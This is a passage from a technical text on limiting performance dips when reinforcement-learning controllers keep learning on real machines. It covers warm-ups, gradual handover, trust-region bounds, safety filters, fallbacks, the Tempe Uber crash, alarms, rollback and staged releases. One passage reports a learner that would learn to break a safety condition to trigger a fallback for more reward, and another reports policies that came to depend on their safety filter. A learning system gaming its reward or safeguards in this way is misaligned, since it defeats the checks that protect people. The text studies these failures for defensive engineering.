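However, the method counts only the best policy found by the end. A small example from the paper has three trials and two options. One option gives a policy worth 1 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise. The other gives a policy worth 0 with 80% probability, and 2 or 3 with 10% probability each. It is best to try the second option first, because two trials remain for the first option if it fails. In a hospital, that would mean starting with a policy that will probably fail. The method is better suited to a simulator, unless engineers add a limit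 on the safety risk.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls pretraining "not a loophole around safety". All the safety requirements of online control apply once the policy starts collecting data on the real machine.

### Preparing the start

Cautious pretraining can leave value estimates far too low, which makes performance more likely to drop in the first days of online learning. Suppose the pretrained policy's usual action is worth 10, but pretraining has pushed its estimated value down to 4. Once the controller tries a new action worth 5, that action looks better, and the policy switches to it. Cal-QL, one of the algorithms in the kitchen experiment, avoids this by using *calibrated* values. It keeps the policy's estimated values from falling below the value of the recorded behaviour. If the old controller earned 8 in that situation, the estimate stays at 8 or above, and the policy doesn't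 switch to the action worth 5.

Calibration costs little, but as Cal-QL's drop in the kitchen experiment showed, it isn't enough once the recorded data are gone.

Zhou and colleagues therefore add a *warm-up*, in which the pretrained policy runs for 5,000 steps without any updates. Training with SAC (ten value networks, four updates per step) then begins on this new data, without the old recordings or the pessimism used in pretraining. The warm-up data record what happens in the situations the policy actually reaches, so the first value targets depend less on estimates that pretraining pushed too low.

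In three simulated environments, leaving out the warm-up made the results worse or much more variable. Replacing it with 5,000 steps from the old recordings also worked less well, which suggests that the data need to come from the policy that is about to learn. Performance still fell at first with the warm-up, so an engineer can hope for a quicker recovery but should still plan for a dip.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that inserts a plastic peg, a task in which failure harms nobody. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A rival method that learned from scratch with the same recordings still failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, but the policy was scored only before and after learning, so the results do not show how many insertions failed during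 those 7 minutes.

A warm-up takes much longer on slow systems, lasting 17 days at one decision every five minutes and seven months at one an hour. During that time the machine runs the pretrained policy, which may be worse than the old controller. In the later Tianjin study's simulations, the pretrained policy was much less safe than the conventional controller, so a warm-up with it would have been dangerous even before any learning began.

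Researchers disagree about whether to keep the old value function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, keep only the pretrained policy and train a new value function during a short warm-up. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep both the policy and the value function. They freeze the policy while they train a second value function on recorded and new data, then train the policy using a weighted average of the two value functions. This raised final scores by 30% on average, but not on every task. When the recordings were of random behaviour, the score rose from 0.1 to 88.0 on a simulated walker but fell from 94.6 to 90.2 on HalfCheetah.

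Differences in the recordings may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found that the old value function sped up learning in maze tasks, where the recordings covered most situations, but did not help further in some other tasks. A plant whose logs come from one steady controller would probably lose less by starting the value function from scratch.

### Handing over gradually

Even a well-prepared policy can start with only a small part of the work. *Jump-Start*, an earlier method, divides each *episode*, a run with a definite beginning and end, between two policies. A fixed guide policy runs the first part, and a second policy, which keeps learning, runs the rest. At first, the second policy makes only the last decision. The method was designed to speed up exploration, but it should also limit dips, because a mistake near the end of an episode has little time to cause further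 trouble.

The learning policy gets a larger share of control when recent returns come within a set tolerance of the best so far. Wang and colleagues found that a mediocre starting policy needed a larger tolerance than a near-optimal one. Finding the right tolerance would take trials on the real system, which could cause the dips that the method is meant to prevent.

Their *Automatic Jump-Start* replaces the tolerance with an estimate of performance:

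1. The guide and the learning policy start as copies of the same pretrained policy. The guide keeps learning too, but with the cautious algorithm InAC, while the other uses SAC.
2. A separate value function, trained on the recordings, estimates the return with the guide in control of the whole episode. This is the benchmark.
3. After each episode, the algorithm estimates the return of the two policies at their current shares.
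4. If the estimate is at least as high as the benchmark, the learning policy's share grows by a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the shares stay the same.

From one episode to the next, the learning policy can gain control of at most a fixed number of additional steps, equal to twice the episode length divided by the planned number of episodes. With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, that limit is four steps, so the learning policy cannot control a whole episode before episode 250.

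Step 4 can pause the handover but never reverse it. If the learning policy gets worse after it has taken over half the episode, it still controls that half. A real plant would need a separate rule for taking control back. The estimate comes from a value function, so it may also be wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with InAC alone and SAC alone on three simulated robots, using three sets of recordings for each robot. The method's dips were only slightly deeper than InAC's, and its final improvement was larger. Its final improvement was similar to SAC's, with much smaller dips.

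Much of this result came from leaving the old policy in control for many of the steps. In the example runs that started from a near-optimal policy, the learning policy's share levelled off below 100 of 1,000 steps. It grew much faster when the starting policy was mediocre and there was more to gain. The researchers also tried fixed timetables of three shapes for increasing this share and struggled to find one that prevented a dip, so checking performance before each increase seems worthwhile.

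A gradual handover can also slow learning. In tests without the old recordings, Zhou and colleagues found that a version of the original Jump-Start matched their warm-up method on simulated hand-manipulation tasks but did significantly worse on the maze and kitchen tasks.

On a real system, the end of an episode is not always the safest point to start giving the new policy control. A car's trip may end outside a school. In a batch process, an error in the last hour can spoil the product after all the ingredients and energy have been used. Hospital heating runs continuously, so even if engineers treated each day as an episode, a cold evening would affect the next morning. They could instead hand over one area at a time, starting with storerooms and offices. Wang and colleagues did not test this approach, but it follows the same principle of giving the new policy control first where mistakes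 matter least.

### Limiting each update

An engineer can also limit how much the policy changes at once. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower limit on performance after an update:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

- η(new) is the new policy's true expected return.
- L(new) is its estimated return, calculated as if it would meet the same situations as the old policy.
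- γ is the discount factor.
- α is the largest change to the policy in any situation, measured as half the sum of the changes in the action probabilities.
- ε is the size of the largest *advantage*, positive or negative, of any action in any situation. An action's advantage is the extra return it brings compared with the old policy's average choice there.

The last term of the formula is a penalty for the error in L. The error arises because the new policy's actions lead to situations that the old policy would not have met, and L does not account for them. The penalty depends on α squared because the error occurs only when the policy departs from the old behaviour twice, first to reach a new situation and then to act differently in it.

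At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² × εα² = 39,600εα². Suppose a controller opens a valve to 40% with probability 0.90 and to 50% with probability 0.10, and an update changes these probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11. Then α is 0.01 and the penalty is 3.96ε. The estimated gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 2ε, so the formula cannot guarantee an improvement even for this small change.

| Largest change, α | Largest possible estimated gain | Penalty | Best guaranteed change in return |
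|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20ε | 396ε | −376ε |
| 0.01 | 2ε | 3.96ε | −1.96ε |
| 0.005 | 1ε | 0.99ε | +0.01ε |
| 0.0025 | 0.5ε | 0.25ε | +0.25ε |
| 0.001 | 0.2ε | 0.04ε | +0.16ε |

The guarantee is therefore useful only if no probability shifts by more than about half a percentage point in any situation. A controller that always picks a single setting cannot make a change that small, because switching to another setting gives α = 1. The proof also assumes the learner knows every advantage exactly, but wrong values are a main cause of dips.

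*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a 2 in place of the 4. If the other terms have the same meaning, this raises the limit to about one percentage point, which is still tiny.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps "very small", so their practical algorithm sets a looser limit on the average change across situations. They chose a fixed limit over an adjustable penalty because, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, no single penalty strength works well across problems, or even throughout one problem.

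*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a guarantee that uses the average change in the policy, which is easier to work with than the maximum. But for safety, the average has the drawback that a large change in a rare situation barely affects it. If hard frost makes up 1% of a hospital's hours, a policy could change completely in frost and raise the average by only 0.01. An engineer should therefore also check the largest change, particularly in rare and dangerous situations.

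These limits also apply to only one update at a time, so a hundred nightly updates of 0.01 each could add up to a complete change of behaviour. PROTO, one of the protected methods that Wang and colleagues tested, penalises changes to the policy during fine-tuning but did not always prevent a dip.

### Testing an update before using it

*High-confidence policy improvement* allows larger changes but adopts a new policy only if recorded data show that it is probably no worse. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, apply it to a driving policy:

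1. The current policy drives and records its trips, which the system divides into training data and test data.
2. The learner trains a candidate policy on the training data.
3. The system estimates the candidate's return from the test data. It gives more weight to trips that the candidate would have been more likely to produce.
4. By resampling the test data many times, it finds a lower limit that the candidate's return probably exceeds.
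5. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this lower limit is at least as high as the current policy's estimated return.

The reported returns are 45% to 108% higher than those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, depending on the traffic situation. These gains measure how well the resulting policy drives, but not how often an accepted update made the policy worse.

The weighting in step 3 works poorly for long runs. For each decision, it divides the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios together. Suppose the old policy chose each of two valve settings half the time, and the candidate chooses one of them 55% of the time. If each run has 100 decisions, the weights are so uneven that 100 recorded runs are about as informative as 37 equally weighted ones. If each run has 1,000 decisions, 21,000 recorded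 runs are about as informative as one. A cautious test will then reject nearly every candidate, including good ones.

The method also works only if the old policy sometimes varied its actions. If a hospital's old controller always opened the valve to 40% under given conditions, reweighting the data can't show what opening it to 50% would have done.

The chance of accepting a worse policy grows with the number of updates. If each accepted update has a 5% chance of being worse than the last, and these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 is worse. An operator who updates the policy every night should set a much stricter limit on the chance of a worse policy at each update.

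Mixing the old and new policies can make the test easier to pass. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a version that tries mixtures in steps of 10%, from all old to all new, and keeps the one with the highest lower limit. The paper's own method instead requires the new policy to copy the old one wherever there are too few data to judge an action, as summarised in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019).

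That rule suits a hospital well. The logs hold thousands of mild nights but only a handful of severe ones, so the learner could adjust the heating in mild weather and keep the old control during hard frost. However, it would learn little about frost, since it would never try anything new then. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, relax the rule by allowing larger changes where the estimates are more certain. They report that this gives better results than the strict version and still keeps a guarantee.

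### Choosing what to preserve

Some of these methods protect the pretrained policy, and others what is in the recordings. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests preserving whichever has the higher return. The paper tested this guide in 63 simulated settings, each a combination of task, recordings and pretraining algorithm.

| Pretrained policy compared with recordings | What to preserve | How | Guide correct |
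|---|---|---|---|
| Better | The policy | Warm-up, or keep the cautious pretraining algorithm | 24 of 32 |
| About equal | Either | Either approach | 2 of 8 |
| Worse | The recordings | Take half of every training batch from them | 19 of 23 |

The guide was right in 45 of 63 settings and predicted the opposite of what happened in 3. In the other 15, it predicted a winner where there was no clear difference, or no clear difference where there was a winner. Always protecting the policy would have been right in only 27 settings, so the guide is worth using, except when the two returns are close.

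Mistaking a weak policy for a strong one can destabilize training. In one example, the pretrained policy was worse than the recordings, and a warm-up without the old data let the error on those data rise above 1,000 and the value estimates diverge. When the policy was better than the recordings, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge.

To apply the guide, an engineer has to know the pretrained policy's true return, which normally means running the policy on the real machine for a while. Using the learned value function instead would avoid that run, but it gave the wrong recommendation in 30% of the settings.

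A plant with a competent old controller will often be in the last row of the table. The simulated Tianjin policy was, because it started out worse than the controller that produced its training data. Such a plant should keep its logs and continue training on them. If it cannot keep them, perhaps because they contain private data, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) offer a partial substitute in *Freeze, Don't Clone*. Their methods include a model of the recorded behaviour, and fine-tuning without the recordings went substantially better when they froze this model than when they kept fitting it to new data.

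The guide is seriously limited for real systems because it recommends the approach that learns best, which may not have the smallest dip. An engineer at a hospital should therefore rule out resetting the network to random weights, however good the final score.

### Shallow dips or fast learning

Most measures that make a dip smaller also slow improvement. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, continuing with the cautious pretraining algorithm gave small early drops but limited later gains. It beat the warm-up in only 5 of the 32 settings with a strong pretrained policy, and in those 5 the policy was already near-optimal. *ANCHOR* likewise found that keeping CQL's penalty on untried actions during online learning can lower the final success rate.

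Fast learning can quickly make up the return lost in a dip. In the hospital's eight-day example, the controller lost 97 points in its first five days, but by day 8 it was gaining 8 points a day more than the old control. Suppose it stays at that level, while a cautious controller never dips but improves by only 0.1 points a day. The fast learner's total return overtakes the cautious one's on day 22. An operator who looked only at return would choose the fast learner for any run longer than three weeks, even though wards spent 25 hours below 18 °C in the first five days, instead of the usual 5 hours.

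The right learning speed also depends on how good the existing controller is. If it is poor, slow learning prolongs its faults, and a faster method may even reduce the total harm. Speed has less to offer when the controller is already good, and a dip can lose more performance. A hospital with decent heating should therefore accept slow learning, whereas a welding laboratory with spare steel can tolerate a deep dip that lasts three minutes.

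## How to keep a dip from causing harm

A bad policy causes harm only if its actions reach the machine, so an engineer who can't prevent a dip can still limit its consequences by blocking unsafe actions. In the Indiana house, for example, a fixed rule stopped the learning controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C.

The quality of the policy still matters, because every protection sometimes fails. In the 2026 driving simulations by Li and colleagues, the filter corrected 0.7% of actions with the full training method and 37% with the simpler one. At ten decisions a second, that is about 250 and 13,300 corrections an hour. If the filter missed one dangerous action in 1,000, a dangerous action would get through about once every four hours with the full method and about 13 times an hour with the simpler one. With the filter on throughout training, the study's safety cost averaged 0.18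 with the full method and 18.22 with the simpler one.

### Safety filters

Many safety filters use a *barrier function*, h, which measures how far the system is from a forbidden state. It is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action and accepts it only if

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state)

where ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The margin may therefore shrink, but only by a fixed fraction at each step.

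Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 10 m here. A suitable barrier is the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

The car makes ten decisions a second, ρ is 0.8, and the policy proposes to hold the car's speed. Holding its speed would bring the car 1 m closer at each step, so h would fall by 1.

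| Distance to obstacle | h now | h after holding speed | Lowest h allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 9 | 8 | Accepts the action |
| 15 m | 5 | 4 | 4 | Accepts it, just |
| 12 m | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | Brakes at about 3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −1 | 0 | Brakes fully, at 5 m/s² |

A lower ρ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. At ρ = 0 it would let the car hold its speed until 11 m from the obstacle, and at ρ = 0.95 it would intervene from 30 m.

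At 9 m the car has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A filter that checked only for contact would accept such states, so the filter has to keep the system in states where a safe action still exists. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call these states the control invariant safe set. For the car, a school formula is enough to find this set. For a complicated machine there may be no formula, but the filter can simulate a simple backup controller instead. In the paper's pendulum task, the filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps (five seconds) under the backup controller. If any predicted state breaks the limit, the backup controller acts immediately.

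Filters also differ in how strongly they respond. Some switch completely to the backup controller, which would make the car brake fully at 12 m. Others make the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, which is why the car in the table brakes at only 3 m/s² at that distance.

The filter's protection depends on how accurate its predictions are. Li and colleagues prove that if each prediction overstates the barrier by at most ε, then h never falls below −ε/(1 − ρ), provided the system starts in a safe state and the filter can always find an acceptable action. For the car, an error of up to 0.1 m per step could lower h to −0.5 m, so the engineer should require an extra half metre of clearance. The proof covers the moments when the filter checks the vehicle but not the intervals between them.

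Larger errors break the guarantee. If a wet road reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. At 12 m the filter still calculates a margin of 2 m, although a collision is already unavoidable. Designing the filter for wet roads would solve this, but it would then intervene from 17.5 m on dry roads too.

A filter also protects only against the hazards in its model. The barrier above doesn't include the car behind, so it would allow braking that causes a rear-end collision. In the reactor example, a filter might keep the temperature below 80 °C, the normal point of no return. If deposits cut the cooling by 20%, that point drops to 70 °C. At 75 °C, the reaction would already be running away, but the filter would still show five degrees of margin.

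### Correcting actions with a learned cost

Few chemical plants have a model accurate enough for a barrier. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, published in July 2025, replaces the barrier with a cost that a neural network learns from plant records. The cost is the distance of the polymer concentration and the temperature from their targets. Before each action reaches the reactor, the method moves it a little in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

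corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the cost

Suppose the predicted penalty for changing the coolant temperature by *a* degrees is (*a* + 2)², which is lowest at *a* = −2. The policy outputs +1, where the slope is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. With a step size of 0.1, the corrected change is 1 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.4 degrees, which is closer to −2.

This works because the cost in the example has a single lowest point. The cost predicted by an ordinary network can have several low points, and its slope may lead the wrong way. The researchers therefore restricted their network to bowl-shaped (convex) costs. The restricted network predicted less accurately, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network, but its corrections lowered the cost more reliably. For the coolant temperature, the two networks often recommended opposite changes.

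The tests used a simulated polymer reactor with one decision every 30 minutes. On the scale below, 0 is the worst run in the records of conventional control and 100 is the best.

| Policy | Startup | Change to lower grade | Change to higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the records | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| The same, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Offline reinforcement learning (IQL) | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
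| The same, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Correction helped the weak policy most, which is encouraging for plant operators who expect a dip. It hardly changed the strong policy's average, and slightly lowered it in startup. But the worst run matters more for safety than the average, and correction improved the strong policy's worst startup run from 72.7 to 81.1.

Neither policy was learning during these tests. The weak one was mostly too slow, but a policy in a dip may try actions unlike any in the records, and the cost network is also unreliable for such actions. The method also has no forbidden states. The simulated reactor goes into thermal runaway at about 365 K, only 10 degrees above its highest target, and the corrections made the weak policy overshoot in some runs. A step size that is too large could make the process unstable. A real plant would still need a hard temperature limit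 that doesn't depend on the network.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter changes the data the policy learns from. Suppose a policy proposes to hold its speed towards a parked truck, and the filter brakes instead. If the learner credits the good outcome to the proposed action, it will assign a high value to driving at trucks. Li and colleagues avoid this by recording both actions. They use the outcome to update the value of the action the vehicle took, and train the policy to imitate the filter's correction.

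Even so, a policy might come to rely on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation to test this. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers used ten random starting points for each setting and tested the finished policies with the filter on and off. These are the success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with the type of filter that simulates a backup controller:

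| Task | Penalty for each intervention | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In one study, policies trained with a safety filter sometimes became dependent on it. This varied even between runs with identical settings, so one successful run doesn't rule out dependence in the next. Penalising the policy when the filter intervened made dependence less likely but did not eliminate it. In two-dimensional docking, the penalty also lowered the success rate with the filter on.

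Filters that switched to a backup controller at the last moment generally produced better policies than those that made small corrections earlier. The researchers think this is because late intervention lets the policy experience more varied situations. On a real machine, however, late intervention also leaves less room for error. Training with no filter and a penalty for every actual violation produced good policies most consistently, but this is acceptable only in a simulator.

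In the vehicle tests by Li and colleagues, the policy did not become dependent on the filter. With the filter off, the pretrained policy succeeded in 65% of trials on a figure-of-eight course around two obstacles. After learning with the filter on, it succeeded in all 20 trials with the filter off. Training the policy to imitate the filter's corrections seems to have helped. In simulation, omitting this training reduced the share of safe trips without the filter from 100% to 86% and raised the correction rate from 0.7% to 5.0%.

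A policy that depends on its safety filter can run well for years if the filter never fails, but the filter is then the only protection left. Engineers should therefore test the policy without the filter in a simulator, because switching it off on the real machine would expose people to whatever it had been preventing.

### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller takes over completely when the learning policy is in trouble. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version for online learning. Its learner distributed requests among ten simulated servers. Whenever the longest queue exceeded 100 requests, a simple rule took over and sent each new request to the shortest queue. The learner regained control once the queues were short enough.

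The researchers changed the workload three times, for example by doubling the number of requests. Each time, the learned policy quickly drove a queue past the limit. The fallback kept every queue below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds while the learner adapted, but the system collapsed when it ran without the fallback.

The queues still grew well past 100 before they shrank, so the switching point needs a safety margin. A ward also keeps cooling for a while after the old heating control takes over, so if its temperature must not fall below 18 °C, the switch may have to come at 19 °C.

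The learner receives a penalty whenever the fallback is active. Mao and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the learner would quickly learn to break the safety condition and trigger the fallback, which earns more reward than an untrained policy. Heavy use of the fallback can also prolong the dip, because their learning algorithm had to discard data from periods when the fallback chose the actions.

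A fallback must be able to recover the system from whatever state it is in at the switch, so the fallback's capacity determines how late the switch can be. Sending requests to the shortest queue works from any state, as long as the servers are not overloaded. In the earlier reactor example, normal cooling can bring the temperature back only from below 80 °C, so an old controller that takes over at 81 °C will fail, however well it performed before. Emergency cooling that is 50% stronger and works immediately could recover the reactor from up to about 90 °C.

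A car may have no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe. Mao and colleagues give self-driving as an example of a system without one. Stopping is reasonable on an empty street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing.

Later work tries to switch before the system is in a bad state. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do so when the learned policy's decisions look unreliable. They compare three signals:

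- The recent situations are unlike those in the training data.
- Five copies of the policy, trained from different random starting points, disagree about the action.
- Five copies of the value function disagree about the expected return.

In preliminary tests on a video-streaming system, a learned policy for choosing picture quality beat a simple, established rule on familiar network conditions but was usually worse on unfamiliar ones, sometimes by a wide margin. Switching to the rule when a warning signal was triggered kept much of the policy's benefit and limited the loss, though the results depended heavily on which signal was used.

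The version that detects unfamiliar situations switches only after three consecutive warnings, or about 12 seconds of video, so that it doesn't react to a single odd reading. In a car making ten decisions a second, three warnings would take 0.3 seconds, during which the car would travel about 4 m at 50 km/h. The study also used a fixed policy. In an online learner, all five copies would have to keep learning, and they might agree on the same mistake if they trained on the same misleading data.

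Hamilton and colleagues take a more direct approach, simulating the backup controller to check whether it could still succeed from the predicted state. Li and colleagues use a similar check in their filter, which accepts a planned stretch of driving only if it ends where a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe. Both checks depend on a good model of the machine, whereas a queue limit only requires counting what is in the queue.

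### Human takeover

A human supervisor can recognise dangers that nobody programmed into a filter, but has to be watching when they arise. The best-documented failure of human supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle running experimental self-driving software struck and killed a pedestrian. The software was not learning online, so a performance dip did not cause the crash, but the operator had the same job as a supervisor of a learning car.

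According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
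| 5.6 s | The software detects the pedestrian, but classifies her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent, and its design leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The operator took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel, and the car covered about 17 m in that time, so a warning 1.2 seconds before impact was almost useless. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was still roughly 105 m away. If we assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 60 m. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

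The operator had been distracted throughout the trip and spent 34% of the 31 minutes before the crash on her phone, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works.

They also blamed Uber, which had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, giving the remaining operator more to do. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, started monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo systems available again.

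The case also shows how several protections can fail together. The software tracked the pedestrian until the crash but never predicted her path correctly. A safety filter using the same predictions would have calculated that the road was clear. A filter with its own sensors, or at least its own simpler way of detecting obstacles, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

Tempe is one case, so it does not show how often supervisors miss something. But complacency is a particular problem for online learning because a dip can follow a long period of improvement, as one did on the Tianjin campus.

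Even very good supervisors would miss more of the takeovers needed during a dip, because there would be more of them. In the earlier example with 1,000 cars, a 20-minute dip raises the takeovers needed from about 170 to 3,300. If supervisors miss one in 100, missed takeovers rise from about 2 to 33. Telling supervisors when the policy has changed would let them know when to be most alert, but this would help little if the policy changed every few seconds.

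Slower systems such as hospital heating are much easier to supervise, because nobody has to watch them continuously as long as an alarm goes off in time.

### Alarms and rollback

An alarm that reacts to every bad reading will often be wrong, but waiting for more evidence delays the response. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which engineers had added to Uber's software to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It held back planned braking for one second while alerting the operator, and in the Tempe crash that second was most of the time left before impact.

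The hospital is under less pressure when weighing false alarms against delayed detection. Suppose the heating system's daily return usually averages 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and a mild dip lowers the average to 90. The alarm rules in the table all assume that daily returns are normally distributed.

| Alarm when | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the dip | Return lost by then |
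|---|---|---|---|
| One day is below 95 | 6 days | 1.2 days | 12 |
| One day is below 90 | 44 days | 2 days | 20 |
| One day is below 85 | 2 years | 6.3 days | 63 |
| The running total exceeds 12.6 | 2 years | about 3 days | about 32 |

The running total in the last row starts at zero. Each day the hospital adds 95 minus that day's return, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Returns of 91, 88 and 92 would bring it to 4, 11 and 14, which triggers the alarm on the third day, although none of those returns is below 85. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It detects the dip in about half the time the third rule takes, with no more false alarms, because it also counts moderately bad days.

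The choice of rule matters mainly for mild dips. If the return fell to 60, all four rules would almost certainly detect it on the first day. The hospital also needs a separate alarm for hours below 18 °C. No rule can detect a dip before the data arrive, which is a serious limit in factories with slow quality tests.

Once the alarm has gone off, the simplest response is rollback. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, automated both steps for simulated robots:

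1. The policy learns for 30 episodes.
2. The learner freezes it, runs it for another 20 episodes, and saves the policy with its 20 returns.
3. The method compares these returns with those of every earlier saved policy. It pairs each new return with each old one, which gives 400 pairs, and counts how often the new return is higher.
4. If the new policy wins less than 10% of the pairs against any earlier policy, the learner goes back to the one that beat it most clearly.

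The comparison depends only on which return is higher, so a few extreme results can't dominate it. Storage isn't a problem because most such networks took up only a few megabytes. The method improved performance in five of six tasks with DDPG, a learning algorithm prone to instability, but made little difference with the more stable TD3.

The 10% threshold suits a simulator better than a hospital. False alarms are very rare, because two equally good policies would each win about half the pairs and chance would almost never reduce that to 10%. But if the returns are normally distributed, the test has less than an even chance of triggering until average performance has fallen by about 1.8 standard deviations. In the hospital that is 9 points, so the test would usually miss a lasting loss of 5.

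The test is also slow. If each day is an episode, the hospital would learn for 30 days and test for 20, so a dip on the first day could last seven weeks before a rollback. For the last 20 days, the hospital would be running a frozen policy that was already making wards cold. Dasagi and colleagues chose their threshold based on the learner's reward in a simple balancing task. An operator concerned with safety would choose a more sensitive threshold and accept some unnecessary rollbacks.

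A false alarm usually does little harm if the saved policy is good, because the plant only loses its most recent improvement for a while. But frequent rollbacks can stop the learner from making progress, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

Rolling back to a saved policy doesn't undo damage the dip has already caused. Like any other fallback, the saved policy must be able to handle the state the system is in when it takes over.

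Comparing a new policy with past results can also mislead, because a policy tested in October will beat almost any policy tested in January if the reward counts energy use. As with the car fleet, running the new and old policies at the same time is better. Mao and colleagues suggest a similar test for video streaming, with a learner and a fixed rule handling different streams in the same network.

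### Releasing to a few machines first

An operator with many machines can make this comparison on a few of them before updating the rest. In the fleet example, an update that doubles the crash rate would cause an expected 0.8 extra crashes if 1,000 cars drove with it for eight hours. If only ten cars receive it at first, they drive 4,000 km in that time, and the expected number falls to 0.008.

Ten cars would almost never crash in eight hours, so the company has to count takeovers instead. Suppose takeovers normally happen once per 100 km and the update doubles them too. The ten cars would need about 80 takeovers instead of 40. If the company withdraws any update that leads to more than 55 takeovers, it will catch this one more than 99% of the time and reject a harmless update about 1% of the time.

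| | All 1,000 cars at once | Ten cars first |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in eight hours | 400,000 km | 4,000 km |
| Expected extra crashes | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Expected takeovers, normal policy | 4,000 | 40 |
| Expected takeovers, worse policy | 8,000 | 80 |

A smaller deterioration takes longer to detect. If takeovers rose by 10%, the ten cars would have 44 instead of 40, which is well within normal variation. To detect a rise that small, the company could extend the release to 100 cars for several days before including the rest. The trial cars should also drive on a representative mix of roads. Testing ten cars in a dry suburb shows little about how the policy handles snow, which the other 990 may encounter on the first day.

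The policy has to stay fixed during each trial, so a learner that updates every few seconds can't use this procedure directly. The company can instead let the learner train continuously on data from the whole fleet and release a fixed copy every few days. Each release may still be worse than the last, but the dip then affects only ten cars for eight hours.

A plant with one reactor cannot divide the risk in this way. It can run the new policy in shadow mode first, as the hotels do, but nobody can observe the effects of its actions until the policy takes control. For the first hours afterward, the plant depends on its temperature limits, its fallback and the people on shift.

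## What laws and standards require

In the European Union, a machine may change its own behaviour after approval if its manufacturer planned for the change and assessed the risks beforehand. A change outside that plan can require a new assessment. European rules for cars are harder to reconcile with learning in use, because they are written for software that changes one version at a time. In the United States, the federal government does not approve cars before sale.

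None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how deep a performance dip may be or how long it may last.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to show, through a *conformity assessment*, that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use. A later change is a *substantial modification*, and requires a new assessment, if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Repeating the assessment after each such change would be unworkable for a controller that updates itself every night.

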